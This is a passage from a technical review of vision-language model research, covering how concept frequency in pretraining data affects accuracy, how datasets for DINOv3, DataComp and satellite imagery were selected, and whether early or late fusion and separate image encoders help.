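The trend held when the team changed the prompts, counted only captions or only images, or used CLIP variants with other training losses. It also held when they took a set of 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to ImageNet's validation photographs, and when they tested a model trained on 30 million computer-generated image-caption pairs. The trend was weaker in 24 image generators. Human ratings from an earlier project did not follow it consistently, so the team asked six people to judge generated portraits of 360 public figures. The portraits were more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the captions.

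More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Concept counts were also correlated across datasets (0.63 to 0.97), so a larger web crawl mostly adds more of what is already common. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! with 130,000 images covering 290 of the rarest concepts. OpenAI's ViT-Base CLIP scored 37.9% on it, about 30 points below its ImageNet score. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a set of about 2 billion image-text pairs, the gap fell from 25 points for the smallest model to 17 for the largest.

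### Objections to the frequency result

The formula compares different concepts, so it doesn't measure what happens when a developer adds images of one concept and changes nothing else. Rare concepts also tend to be harder. Let It Wag! includes aircraft variants and bird species that look very similar to others and would be difficult to classify even with plenty of examples. The computer-generated set helps somewhat because its mix of concepts differs from the web's, but it doesn't separate frequency from difficulty either.

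The table also shows that the number of matching pairs for a concept explains only part of a model's accuracy on it. Concepts with 10 to 100 matching pairs score 32% after training on CC-12M and 57% after training on LAION-400M. The two groups contain different concepts, so the comparison is rough, but the 25-point gap suggests that images of related things help a lot. A model that has learned many kinds of leaf damage probably needs fewer examples to learn a new kind.

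The counts can also be too low, because the team set a strict threshold for RAM++ to avoid false tags, knowing that it would miss some true ones. A concept with a count of zero may therefore still appear in the data. Udandarao and colleagues write that models do significantly worse on zero-count concepts. This holds for the three smaller datasets, but two of the three LAION-400M models scored higher on zero-count concepts than on those with 1 to 10 matches.

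Let It Wag! was supposed to exclude zero-count concepts, but its published statistics list three: "Red-necked Grebe", "SR-20 aircraft" and "Globe-flower". All three have hyphens, and captions often spell the last two "SR20" and "globeflower", so the search may have missed them. Random errors of this kind usually make a measured slope too shallow, so the true effect of frequency could be larger than the table suggests.

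Synonyms and ambiguous words distort the counts more systematically. A caption that uses the Latin name *Puccinia* for wheat rust doesn't count towards "wheat rust". Words such as "watch", "fly" and "bear" have several meanings, and "dog" covers many breeds that ImageNet treats separately. Udandarao and colleagues think this is why accuracy dips for the most common concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M.

### New combinations of familiar objects

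If CLIP can recognise objects in combinations absent from its training data, it needs fewer examples than there are possible scenes. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using the same counting method. They took two standard sets of captioned photographs and kept only the examples whose objects all appeared in a model's pretraining data, but never all together. They scored each model by the share of searches that returned the right photograph or caption among the first ten results.

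When searching for photographs by caption, CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. It did slightly worse when searching for captions by photograph. In both cases, the average frequency of the separate objects predicted success. The average was a geometric mean,

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · f_n)^(1/n),

so an object with 100 examples and one with 1,000,000 have an average of 10,000. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that the rarer object is the bottleneck. Strictly, a tenfold increase in either object raises this average by the same amount. But for the rare object a tenfold increase takes 900 new images, and for the common one it takes 9 million, so collecting the rare object is far cheaper.

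*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy also varies with how often concepts occur together in the pretraining data. It tested CLIP on computer-generated images that pair an ImageNet object with an accessory, and measured how much more often the two concepts occur together in the data than chance would predict. Accuracy rose with this measure (correlation 0.97) and was 14 points lower for pairs that rarely occur together than for those that often do. Larger models helped only a little.

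The two findings are compatible because finding a photograph among the first ten search results is easier than naming its main object correctly. CLIP can therefore retrieve photographs of new combinations and still classify them less accurately than familiar ones. A leaf-disease model might likewise do worse on a familiar disease when it appears on an unfamiliar crop.

### How Meta chose DINOv3's images

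If accuracy grows with the logarithm of frequency, balancing a dataset should help rare concepts while barely hurting common ones. Suppose we replace 9,000 of the million images of a common concept with images of a concept that has only a thousand. With b at 6, the common concept loses about 0.02 points and the rare one gains 6. This assumes that frequency causes the accuracy. The correlation doesn't establish that, but experiments on whole datasets can test it.

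DINOv3's training data is the best-documented large example. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation. They used DINOv2 to compute an embedding for each image, then grouped similar embeddings with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a set number of cluster centres. This produced 200 million clusters, averaging 85 images each. They grouped those clusters into 8 million larger ones, then repeated the process to get 800,000, 100,000 and finally 25,000.

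One round of clustering would not be enough, because k-means places many centres wherever images are plentiful. Thousands of clusters might contain selfies and only a few contain plants, so taking the same number of images from each cluster would still favour selfies. In later rounds, each cluster counts once, however many images it holds, which evens out the groups.

Balanced sampling then divides the target number of images as equally as possible among the groups at each level, starting from the broadest. Suppose a pool of 1,000 images has 900 selfies, 80 meals and 20 leaves, and the target is 100. A random sample would contain about 90 selfies, 8 meals and 2 leaves. An equal share would be about 33 of each, but there are only 20 leaves, so balanced sampling takes them all and splits the remaining 80 places evenly, giving 40 selfies, 40 meals and 20 leaves. Meta used this method to select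 1.689 billion images from the Instagram pool and calls the resulting set LVD-1689M.

The training mix had two other sources. One was a set of images retrieved from the Instagram pool because their embeddings were similar to those of images in chosen seed datasets, to cover subjects that matter for common tasks. The third source was existing public datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of street scenes. A tenth of training steps used only the 1,000-class ImageNet. In the remaining steps, each batch mixed images from all the other sources.

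Siméoni and colleagues tested the selection by training a model on each version of the data for 200,000 steps, a fifth as many as in the main run.

| Training data | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet, unusual views | iNaturalist 2021, species | Paris landmark search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
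| Final mix | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Dataset size can't explain these differences. At DINOv3's usual batch size, 200,000 steps use about 820 million images, less than 5% of the raw pool, so the model trained on raw data never ran out of new images. Selection raised accuracy by only 2.4 points on ImageNet but by 16.9 on iNaturalist species. The frequency results would lead us to expect this gap, since ImageNet has many common objects and iNaturalist has thousands of species that people seldom photograph.

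Retrieval helped more than clustering on ImageNet and species recognition, but less on landmarks and ObjectNet, where it gained only 0.4 points. Clustering scored slightly lower than raw data (79.4% against 80.1%) on a version of the ImageNet test that classifies each image by its nearest neighbours.

Clustering can only rebalance what Instagram users posted and what DINOv2 can distinguish, so Siméoni and colleagues go too far when they write that the clustered set guarantees balanced coverage of all visual concepts on the web. In a fairness test, the finished DINOv3 scored 90.9% on images from the high-income group and 69.6% on those from the low-income group. Gaps in the pool are one possible reason.

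### LingBot-Vision's smaller set

LingBot-Vision got competitive results on dense tasks with less than a tenth as many images. Fu and colleagues selected 161 million images from a pool of 2 billion. They gathered about 143 million of these by retrieval, and the rest came from public datasets included whole, mainly the larger version of ImageNet. They left out the clustering step that balances concepts and sampled images uniformly during training.

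Fu and colleagues conclude that LingBot-Vision's gains come from the training objective rather than from better data. Their small experiment on ImageNet supports this, because it changed only the objective and kept the images identical. The comparison with DINOv3 is weaker evidence, because the seed datasets for retrieval included ADE20K, NYU-Depth v2, Cityscapes and VOC, all of which were then used to test dense prediction. The training set is well matched to those tests, even if it is small and simply chosen. LingBot-Vision's lead over DINOv3 on NYU-Depth v2 could therefore come partly from extra pictures of indoor scenes.

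Fu and colleagues ran their own linear probes on ImageNet, where LingBot-Vision reached 86.3% and DINOv3 87.9%. LingBot-Vision is also much smaller. Training both objectives on both datasets, with networks of the same size, would show how much the objective and the data each contribute. Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that 161 million images can be enough for strong dense features, but only moderate evidence that the objective is responsible.

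### Filtering captioned images

In captioned datasets, an example can also be bad because the text doesn't match the image. Udandarao and colleagues found that the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, whose captions come from Flickr users, and in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M. They also checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand and found similar shares, 40.5% and 7%.

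LAION-400M has fewer mismatches partly because its builders used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, then dropped the pairs below a threshold. This filtering can also reduce coverage. CLIP is weak on Latin species names, so the filter may reject a picture of a rare mushroom correctly captioned with its Latin name. If the filtering rule is published, an attacker can also try to design pairs that pass it.

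DataComp, a benchmark that Gadre and colleagues introduced in 2023, tested filtering under controlled conditions. Participants used the same models and training code and competed only on which examples they chose from a pool of 12.8 billion captioned web images. The organisers' best set, DataComp-1B, contains 1.4 billion. They selected it by combining a CLIP similarity threshold with a rule that kept images in the same clusters as ImageNet's training photographs.

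A ViT-Large CLIP trained on DataComp-1B scored 79.2% zero-shot on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's original CLIP with the same architecture and amount of training. The gap was much larger on Let It Wag!, a test set released a year after DataComp-1B, where the scores were 63.0% and 45.3%. This larger gap is weaker evidence of general improvement than its size suggests, because Let It Wag! contains ImageNet classes such as eggnog and letter openers, and DataComp-1B's second filtering rule favours pictures of those classes.

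More recently, the company DatologyAI tested its own selection pipeline on vision-language models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in a large effect, but the experiment is well designed. The company trained pairs of models with the same architecture, settings and amount of training. One model in each pair used about 10 million examples from a public collection, and the other used DatologyAI's reworked version of that collection.

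The pipeline removed duplicates, filtered out poor examples and changed the proportions of different kinds of data. It also added synthetic examples, some made for particular skills, which goes beyond selecting from existing data, although the paper attributes its results to "data curation alone" in its subtitle. The main comparison changes all of these steps together, so it can't show how much filtering would achieve by itself.

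The reworked data raised the average score over 20 public benchmarks from 53.8% to 65.5% for models with about 2 billion weights. It also raised scores at 1 billion and 4 billion weights, and the 1-billion model trained on it beat the 4-billion model trained on the original data by 7.2 points. Results also varied less between repeated runs, with the average standard deviation for a skill on DatologyAI's own test suite falling from 2.5 points to 0.8.

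Much of the average gain came from grounding, the task of drawing a box around an object that a phrase describes. On the company's suite, the grounding score rose by 57.1 points, and the average over all nine skills rose by 11.3. The average over the eight skills other than grounding rose by 5.6 points.

DatologyAI argues that the grounding gain is real because it appears under every scoring method. The detailed results support this, but they also show that the original model was already finding many of the objects. The centre of its box fell inside the correct region 70% of the time, which rose to 91% with the new data. The share of boxes that fitted tightly rose from 15% to 70%. Much of the gain therefore came from drawing more accurate boxes, which a targeted set of examples can teach.

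### One per cent of a satellite archive

Satellite archives contain many near-identical images of ocean, ice and forest, so they are a good place to test whether a small selection can replace a large set. *Less Is More* (Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues, 2026) used an archive of 2.24 million uncaptioned images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, each covering 10 by 10 kilometres. The team selected 1% of the images, about 22,400, in various ways and trained a ViT-Base from scratch on each selection by masked reconstruction.

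Their method, GeoSelect, scores each image on two kinds of diversity. Local diversity measures how much the patches within an image differ from each other:

L_i = ½ Σ_d log(1 + σ²_{i,d} / ε_d²),

where σ²_{i,d} is the variance of feature d across the patches of image i, and ε_d is the typical value of that variance in the archive. An image of open sea has a low score and a coastline with a harbour has a high one. Global diversity is one minus the image's highest cosine similarity to any image in its cluster with a higher local score. If two harbours have a similarity of 0.98, the less varied one gets a global score of only 0.02. GeoSelect puts both measures on a common scale, adds them, and keeps the top images in each cluster, with fewer places for clusters full of near-duplicates.

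Astruc and colleagues tested the frozen encoders with linear probes on five classification and five segmentation tasks. The table gives the average change in score relative to training on the whole archive, which gave scores of 62.9 on classification and 50.2 on segmentation.

| Images kept (1% unless stated) | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random, spread evenly over the globe | −0.9 | −2.2 |
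| Most built-up areas | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Balanced by type of land cover | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Hierarchical k-means | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Removal of near-duplicates (SemDeDup) | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| GeoSelect | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| The archive's official subset, 11% | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Every model trained for 180,000 steps on about 46 million crops, or about 20 crops per image for the full archive and about 2,000 for a 1% subset. The full archive was not undertrained, because its validation results peaked within that time. Training on a random 1% made the encoder worse, so the benefit came from which images were chosen, not from using fewer of them.

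The hierarchical k-means in the table, which was also used to build DINOv3's clustered set, added only 0.4 points here. Most of GeoSelect's advantage came from local diversity. Choosing images within each cluster by that measure alone gave gains of 2.0 and 2.3 points, as good as the full method. This makes sense for masked reconstruction, since a network can fill in missing patches of open sea without learning much. GeoSelect also helped under a different objective, gaining 3.8 points on classification and 3.4 on segmentation with DINOv2's training method and 10% of the archive.

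GeoSelect's advantage depends on the archive. Astruc and colleagues ran the same test on 302 million small images of the United States, most of them repeat views of the same places. An encoder pretrained on a random 1% of the images scored 0.2 points lower on classification and 0.7 lower on segmentation than one pretrained on all of them. With GeoSelect, the encoder was within 0.2 points of the full-archive result on both tasks. Selection saved storage on this archive but didn't produce a better encoder. The team ran few repeats because pretraining is expensive, and they advise caution about small differences between methods.

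### Selecting data towards the benchmarks

Developers built several of these datasets with particular tests in mind. DataComp-1B favours images that resemble those in ImageNet, DINOv3 trains on ImageNet itself for a tenth of its steps, and LingBot-Vision's retrieval started from the benchmarks used to test the model. Choosing data this way is different from training on the test images, which DatologyAI took steps to remove from its data. It is reasonable when a developer's users have similar tasks, but a high score then shows that the encoder is good at the kind of task its developers planned for, and is weaker evidence of how it will do on others.

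Tasks that played no part in selecting the data give a fairer measure of generality. DatologyAI split its 20 benchmarks by whether they had influenced its data. Scores rose by 15.4 points on the 11 that had and by 7.2 on the other nine. Without the four grounding tests, the gain on the first group was only 4.8 points, so the untargeted benchmarks improved at least as much.

The two groups overlap in the skills they test, such as reading text in images. Two of the nine tests are less similar to the training data. Accuracy at identifying brands from product photographs rose by 5.2 points, and accuracy on questions that compare several images rose by 3.1, although every training example had only one image. Selection therefore seems to improve performance on tasks it did not target, but by less than the headline average suggests.

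The DINOv3 experiment supports the same conclusion. Clustering doesn't select images to match any benchmark, yet it added 11.2 points on species and 21.9 on landmarks. GeoSelect also needs no reference datasets. It gained 2.7 points on a European land-cover test, while a 1% sample taken only from Europe lost 0.1, so matching the test's location did not make up for less varied images. However, Astruc and colleagues compared versions of their method on the same ten tasks they report, so the final version may look slightly better than it would on new tasks.

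The leaf group can't tell from a published average whether an encoder's builders had leaf diseases in mind. A linear probe on the group's own photographs would answer the question more directly, and would take a few minutes of computation for each encoder.

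## Combining vision with language models

A vision-language model can answer a question about a photograph in words because it passes an image encoder's output to a language model. An encoder with a linear probe can identify a leaf's disease, but it can't produce a written answer. Developers disagree about how much of each part they need to train in advance, when images should enter the training, and whether the model needs a separate encoder.

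### Assembling the parts

A language model turns text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a vector, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. To add vision, a developer has to turn an image into vectors of the same length. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical arrangement. Their encoder cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces 256 patch embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. Their smaller language model uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a single linear layer, called the projection, converts each embedding to that length. The projection has about 2.1 million weights (1,024 × 2,048). The language model then processes the 256 image tokens followed by the text.

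The training loss is the usual one for language models, with the image tokens added to the context:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | v_1, …, v_256, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where the v's are image tokens and y_t is the t-th of T text tokens. The image tokens have no loss of their own, so this training improves the detection of lesions only if that helps to predict the text.

Many developers join a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model in two stages. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) first froze both and trained only the projection between them, on a million captioned images. They then trained on 3.5 million instructions with answers, about 2 million of which included images. This second stage, called instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text.

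An encoder-free model does all its visual processing in the language model's layers, without a separate vision network. A linear layer maps the 588 colour values of each 14 by 14 pixel patch directly to a token.

Late fusion means adding images after a language model has been trained on text, and early fusion means mixing them in from the start. This choice is separate from whether to use an image encoder, though some papers use the same two terms for designs with and without one. A developer can train an encoder alongside a language model from the first step, or feed raw image patches to a language model already trained on text.

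### What text alone contributes

Text contains a lot of information about how things look, such as the colour of rust or where a leaf joins its stem. Han and colleagues tested how much this information helps with vision. They pretrained language models on different kinds of text, gave each the same encoder and image data, and compared the results on 16 visual benchmarks. They ran over 100 controlled experiments, mostly on models with 3 billion weights trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

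When each model was trained on only one source, the one trained on a general web crawl did best at everyday questions about images and at reading text and charts. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, or writing about art and food did best on "vision-centric" questions, which involve counting, depth and spatial relations. Small amounts of text describing the visual world helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. Reasoning text kept helping until it made up about 75% of the mixture. The best mixture tested had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text, and averaged 32.7%, compared with 30.7% for the worst.

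Han and colleagues conclude that language models acquire visual reasoning and perception separately, the first mainly from reasoning text and the second from broad, varied text. They think perception also depends more on the encoder and the instruction tuning. More reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy scores with all three encoders they tried, while the perception scores followed no common pattern. Removing perception examples from the instruction tuning also hurt performance more than removing reasoning examples, but the comparison is not fair because there were three times as many perception examples to remove (1.8 million against 0.6 million).

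The largest test doesn't fit this division well. Han and colleagues trained two language models with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens each, one on a mixture chosen for language tasks and the other on a mixture with more reasoning text.

| Share of reasoning text | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 |
| 52% | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 |

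The extra reasoning text produced the largest gains on the two groups of questions that Han and colleagues associate with perception, though it should have helped most with knowledge and vision-centric questions. The choice of text clearly affects visual scores, but the evidence that each kind of text builds a different visual ability is weaker.

A language model that has learned from better text may guess better from the wording of the question, so some of the improvement may not be visual. Brown and colleagues trained and tested a model on a similar set of 16 benchmarks with every image blanked out, and it still averaged 28%.

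### The fusion scaling law

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured how text and image data substitute for each other. They trained language models with an attached SigLIP 2 encoder, first on D₁ tokens of plain text and then on D₂ tokens of a mixture in which a fraction R came from image-text data. Most of the models had 300 million weights. The loss on unseen examples follows

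L = L₀ + A·D^(−α) + σ·B·ρ(R)·Φ.

L₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term describes ordinary learning, which slows as the data D accumulates. The third term is the shift caused by the change in the mixture. This shift lowers the loss on image-text data (σ = −1) and raises it on plain text (σ = +1). The other letters are fitted constants, except ρ and Φ, which are explained below.

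D counts each token by how much it helps with the loss in question. For image-text data,

D = w·D₁ + [R + w(1 − R)]·D₂,

where w is an exchange rate, the value of one text token measured in image-text tokens. Suppose a developer trains on 10 billion text tokens and then on 2 billion more, half text and half captioned images. For the caption loss, w is 0.013. The billion caption tokens count in full, and the 11 billion text tokens count as 0.013 × 11 = 0.143 billion, so D is 1.143 billion. It takes about 77 text tokens to do the work of one caption token.

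The rate is very different for interleaved documents, such as web pages with pictures between the paragraphs. In the same example, the 11 billion text tokens would count as 14.7 billion interleaved tokens (1.34 × 11).

| Loss on | Token used | Value, in tokens of the type being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Plain text | 0.013 |
| Captions | Interleaved | 0.18 |
| Interleaved documents | Plain text | 1.34 |
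| Plain text | Interleaved | 0.77 |
| Plain text | Captions | 0.44 |

Text and interleaved documents are near substitutes because both consist largely of ordinary prose. That isn't evidence that text can replace images, because captions depend much more on what is in the picture, and an interleaved token is worth less than a fifth of a caption token for predicting them. The rate of 0.013 is compatible with the benefits that Han and colleagues found, since answering a question about an image takes reasoning and general knowledge that a short web caption doesn't test.

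In the shift term, B is the largest possible shift and ρ is the part of it that a given mixture produces:

ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R).

This rises from 0 with no image-text data to 1 with nothing else. The constant k is 1.95 for the caption loss and 0.105 for the text loss. In an even mixture of captions and text, ρ is therefore 0.66 for captions and 0.10 for text, so the model gets two-thirds of the possible benefit for a tenth of the possible harm. The last factor,

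Φ = 1 − [1 + (kR + 1 − R)·D₂/τ]^(−β),

rises from 0 towards 1 as training on the mixture continues, at a speed set by τ and β.

### Early or late

If the total amounts of text and captions are fixed and the developer chooses only when the captions start, D is the same for any starting point, so timing affects the loss only through the shift term. Starting later packs the captions into fewer steps, which raises R, so the caption loss falls further and the text loss rises. Liew and colleagues tested this with 56 billion tokens per model. MME and GQA are two sets of questions about images.

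| Model size | Steps before images | R | Caption loss | Text loss | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0 | 0.45 | 1.149 | 3.410 | 67.0% | 41.0% |
| 300 million | 24,000 | 0.78 | 1.049 | 3.534 | 68.8% | 39.7% |
| 300 million | 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.990 | 6.314 | 67.7% | 38.7% |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0.45 | 0.966 | 3.026 | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| 1 billion | 24,000 | 0.78 | 0.903 | 3.159 | 70.9% | 41.6% |
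| 1 billion | 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.871 | 5.854 | 68.4% | 42.1% |

The law predicts these results reasonably well. Φ is close to 1 in runs this long, so for the smaller model the fitted constants imply that moving the start from step 0 to step 24,000 should lower the caption loss by about 0.13 and raise the text loss by about 0.14. The measured changes were 0.10 and 0.12. The law doesn't cover the rows with R = 1, where the second stage contains no text and the model's language ability collapses.

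The advantage of late fusion shrinks in larger models. To fit several sizes at once, Liew and colleagues multiplied B by N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights, and found γ = 0.5 for captions. Quadrupling the model's size therefore halves both the shift and the benefit of packing the captions together. Going from 300 million to 1 billion weights should cut the gap between the earliest and latest schedules by 45%. The measured gap fell by 40%, from 0.159 to 0.095. For text, γ was 0.02, so the harm to language hardly depends on model size.

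The exponent is fitted to the data, and the law does not explain its value. Larger models may have enough spare capacity to learn captions well even when captions are sparse among the text. But spare capacity should also reduce the harm to text performance, and that harm did not shrink in larger models. The largest model in the study had 3.5 billion weights, so the trend may not hold at the sizes companies deploy.

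Lower caption loss did not reliably lead to better answers. In the smaller model, caption loss fell by 14% from the earliest schedule to the latest, while accuracy on GQA dropped by 2.3 points. Answering a question requires recognising what is in the image and understanding the question, and the late schedules improved recognition but weakened understanding. The benchmark results are also noisy. Each correlation between loss and accuracy rests on six schedules, and some change sign between the two model sizes. Liew and colleagues recommend early fusion because it protects language ability and because late fusion did not reliably improve answers to visual questions.

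Brown and colleagues found a much larger penalty for adding images late. They held the number of captioned images fixed and trained a new encoder with a language model of 1.7 billion weights. The model averaged 42.5% on visual questions when training included images from the first step, and between 34.4% and 35.1% when images were added a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.

That penalty may apply only when there is little image data. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues trained a language model on a trillion text tokens, then added a new encoder and trained both on another 333 billion tokens of mixed data. The model scored 48.6%, compared with 49.3% for the same design trained with images throughout. It had received roughly four times as much image-text data as the models in the timing experiment, which may have made up for adding images late.

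### Does the encoder need its own pretraining?

A pretrained encoder gives a vision-language model previously learned features, extra weights used only for images, and a separate processing stage before images and text are combined. Brown and colleagues built four designs to separate the effects of these three additions.

| Design | Pretrained features | Weights used only by images | Separate stage before the language model |
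|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder trained from scratch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder-free | No | No | No |
| In-fusion | No | Yes | No |

They trained every part themselves, including the language models, and compared designs at equal lifetime compute. This is the total computation of all the training stages that produce a model:

C_lifetime = Σ C_s,

where C_s is the cost of stage s in FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. Most earlier comparisons counted only the joint training, so a pretrained encoder looked free. Under lifetime compute, a project with 10.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs that spends 1.5 × 10²¹ on pretraining an encoder has only 8.9 × 10²¹ left for everything else. Brown and colleagues leave out the cost of instruction tuning, which they treat as part of the test.

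The table gives average scores on visual questions for language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Each encoder has 0.4 billion weights. The last column gives the encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet before it was combined with the language model.

| Encoder | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | ImageNet probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 49.0% | 51.2% | – |
| Contrastive (MetaCLIP) | 47.5% | 46.5% | 73.0% |
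| Contrastive, kept frozen | 45.5% | – | 73.0% |
| Self-supervised (WebSSL) | 49.3% | 48.1% | 61.5% |
| Caption-writing (Cap) | 48.3% | 46.6% | 72.0% |

With the smaller language model, the encoder trained from scratch matches the best pretrained one. With the larger language model, it has a clear lead, partly because of how the compute budget was split. Encoder pretraining used more than a quarter of the larger model's total budget of 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Among the pretrained encoders, the one with the worst ImageNet accuracy gave the best visual answers with both language models.

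Developers can download a pretrained encoder for free, so Brown and colleagues ran a second test that did not count the resources used for pretraining. They gave several contrastive encoders the same joint training and varied only how long each had been pretrained. Longer pretraining raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4% but lowered the average score on visual questions from 43.2% to 41.6%. An encoder trained from scratch averaged 43.5% on the same questions.

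A pretrained encoder that was free to update did worse still when Brown and colleagues attached it to a language model that had already finished its text training, which is how developers usually build these systems. It scored 43.5%, against 48.6% for a new encoder. Tripling the learning rate for the vision part narrowed the gap to 46.1% against 49.4%. They suspect that the new encoder adapts to the language model from its first update, while the pretrained one first has to unlearn features that miss fine detail.

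### Does the model need an encoder at all?

Removing the encoder did much more harm than skipping its pretraining. The next table compares designs built around the smaller language model, each with 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Every design except the second adds about 0.4 billion weights to that model.

| Design | Visual questions | Text and charts only | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder from scratch | 44.4% | 38.2% | 49.7% |
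| Encoder-free | 39.0% | 25.2% | 50.7% |
| Encoder-free, wider language model | 38.6% | 29.3% | 51.3% |
| Encoder-free, deeper language model | 38.7% | 26.3% | 51.2% |
| Extra weights in first eight layers, images only | 45.0% | 36.0% | 50.4% |
| Extra weights in first eight layers, all tokens | 42.3% | 30.8% | 51.2% |
| Extra weights in last eight layers, images only | 35.1% | 23.3% | 49.8% |

The encoder-free model scores 5.4 points lower than the model with an encoder overall, and 13 points lower on reading text and charts. A model given blank images scores about 28%, and the encoder-free model achieves roughly two-thirds of the encoder model's gain over that baseline. Making the language model wider or deeper did not help, so the gap isn't simply due to having fewer weights.

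The images-only rows are versions of the in-fusion design, which places the extra weights inside the language model. This design works as well as an encoder if those weights are in the earliest layers, where the image tokens are still close to raw pixels. It is also faster. With 16 requests at a time, the first word of the answer appeared after 171 milliseconds, compared with 210 with an encoder.

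Differences of one or two points in these tables mean little. For example, a second in-fusion version, with some of its extra weights in the attention layers, scored 42.6% at this budget but outscored the first by 49.2% to 48.6% after five times as much training. The encoder's lead over the encoder-free design is more reliable, because it appeared in every comparison from 0.6 billion to 6.4 billion weights. From 1.7 billion weights up, the encoder-free design needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as much computation to reach the same visual score.

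### Why other studies disagree

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. They too trained encoders from scratch, but found that encoder-free models did as well or slightly better, especially at small sizes. After instruction tuning, an encoder-free model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6% on five sets of visual questions, compared with 46.8% for a model with an encoder.

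Brown and colleagues trace the disagreement to two choices. First, Shukor and colleagues trained the encoder at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 times the language model's learning rate and chose the best, but never tried the full rate. When Brown and colleagues repeated the test with a 1-billion-weight model, the encoder version scored 36.3% on visual questions at the full rate, 32.8% at a tenth and 31.2% at a hundredth. The encoder-free version scored 31.0%.

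Second, Shukor and colleagues compared designs mainly by a loss averaged over captions, interleaved documents and plain text. The encoder has almost no effect on the loss for the last two, so the average hides most of its benefit. In one of Brown and colleagues' comparisons, two models had the same average loss but differed by 4.8 points on visual questions.

The learning rate is the better explanation, because the averaged loss can't explain the question-answering scores Shukor and colleagues also reported. Another of their results supports the case for image-only weights. They trained encoder-free models with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's weights. The experts came to specialize in images or text without being assigned to either, particularly in the early layers, and these models outperformed ordinary encoder-free models.

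Brown and colleagues found that caption loss correlated strongly with visual scores (−0.96), whereas Liew and colleagues found no consistent link. This is probably because Brown and colleagues compared designs with the same data mixture and similar language ability, so a lower caption loss mostly reflected better vision. Liew and colleagues compared schedules that traded visual ability for language ability, or the reverse.

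With enough training, encoder-free models might still catch up. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared them with models that used a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. At the largest budget tested, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss on image-text data, but the gap was closing. If the fitted curves continue to hold, they would catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 12 × 10²¹ if developers train each model on five times the most efficient amount of data. They would catch up first on science and mathematics problems, which consist mainly of text and simple diagrams, and much later on captions and reading text in images.

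Brown and colleagues have trained past that point without seeing a crossover. At 31 × 10²¹ FLOPs, their 6.4-billion-weight model scored 54.6% with an encoder and 49.1% without. But they measured the model's answers rather than its loss, and they used dense networks, in which every token passes through all the weights. Chen and colleagues used mixtures of experts and saw image tokens concentrate in a smaller set of experts as training went on. Such a model may develop its own image-only capacity, which would explain why it needs an encoder less. Nobody has yet run Brown and colleagues' comparison on a mixture of experts.

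### Current practice

Most vision-language models still join a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model, but some use other designs. Brown and colleagues report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, while Google's Gemma 4 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling have no encoder. Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has an encoder with 292 million weights.

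Inkling passes its patches through a small four-layer network instead of a single linear layer. Brown and colleagues tested a similar network, which matched their encoder when it compressed 640 by 640 images into 256 tokens, but the encoder used only 224 by 224 images. When both used 224 by 224 images, the four-layer network scored 35.9% and the encoder 44.4%. Higher-resolution images may therefore make up for a missing encoder, but a fair test would use the same images for both designs.

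### What "from scratch" means for a small dataset

The study's joint training used images of only 224 by 224 pixels, although instruction tuning used 448 by 448. Higher resolution throughout, or more images containing text, could change the ranking. Brown and colleagues also chose the proportion of image data using the encoder trained from scratch, which may have slightly favoured that encoder. More importantly, they pretrained their encoders on the same pool of images they used for joint training. A public encoder such as SigLIP 2 has learned from billions of other images, and the study doesn't rule out a benefit from those.

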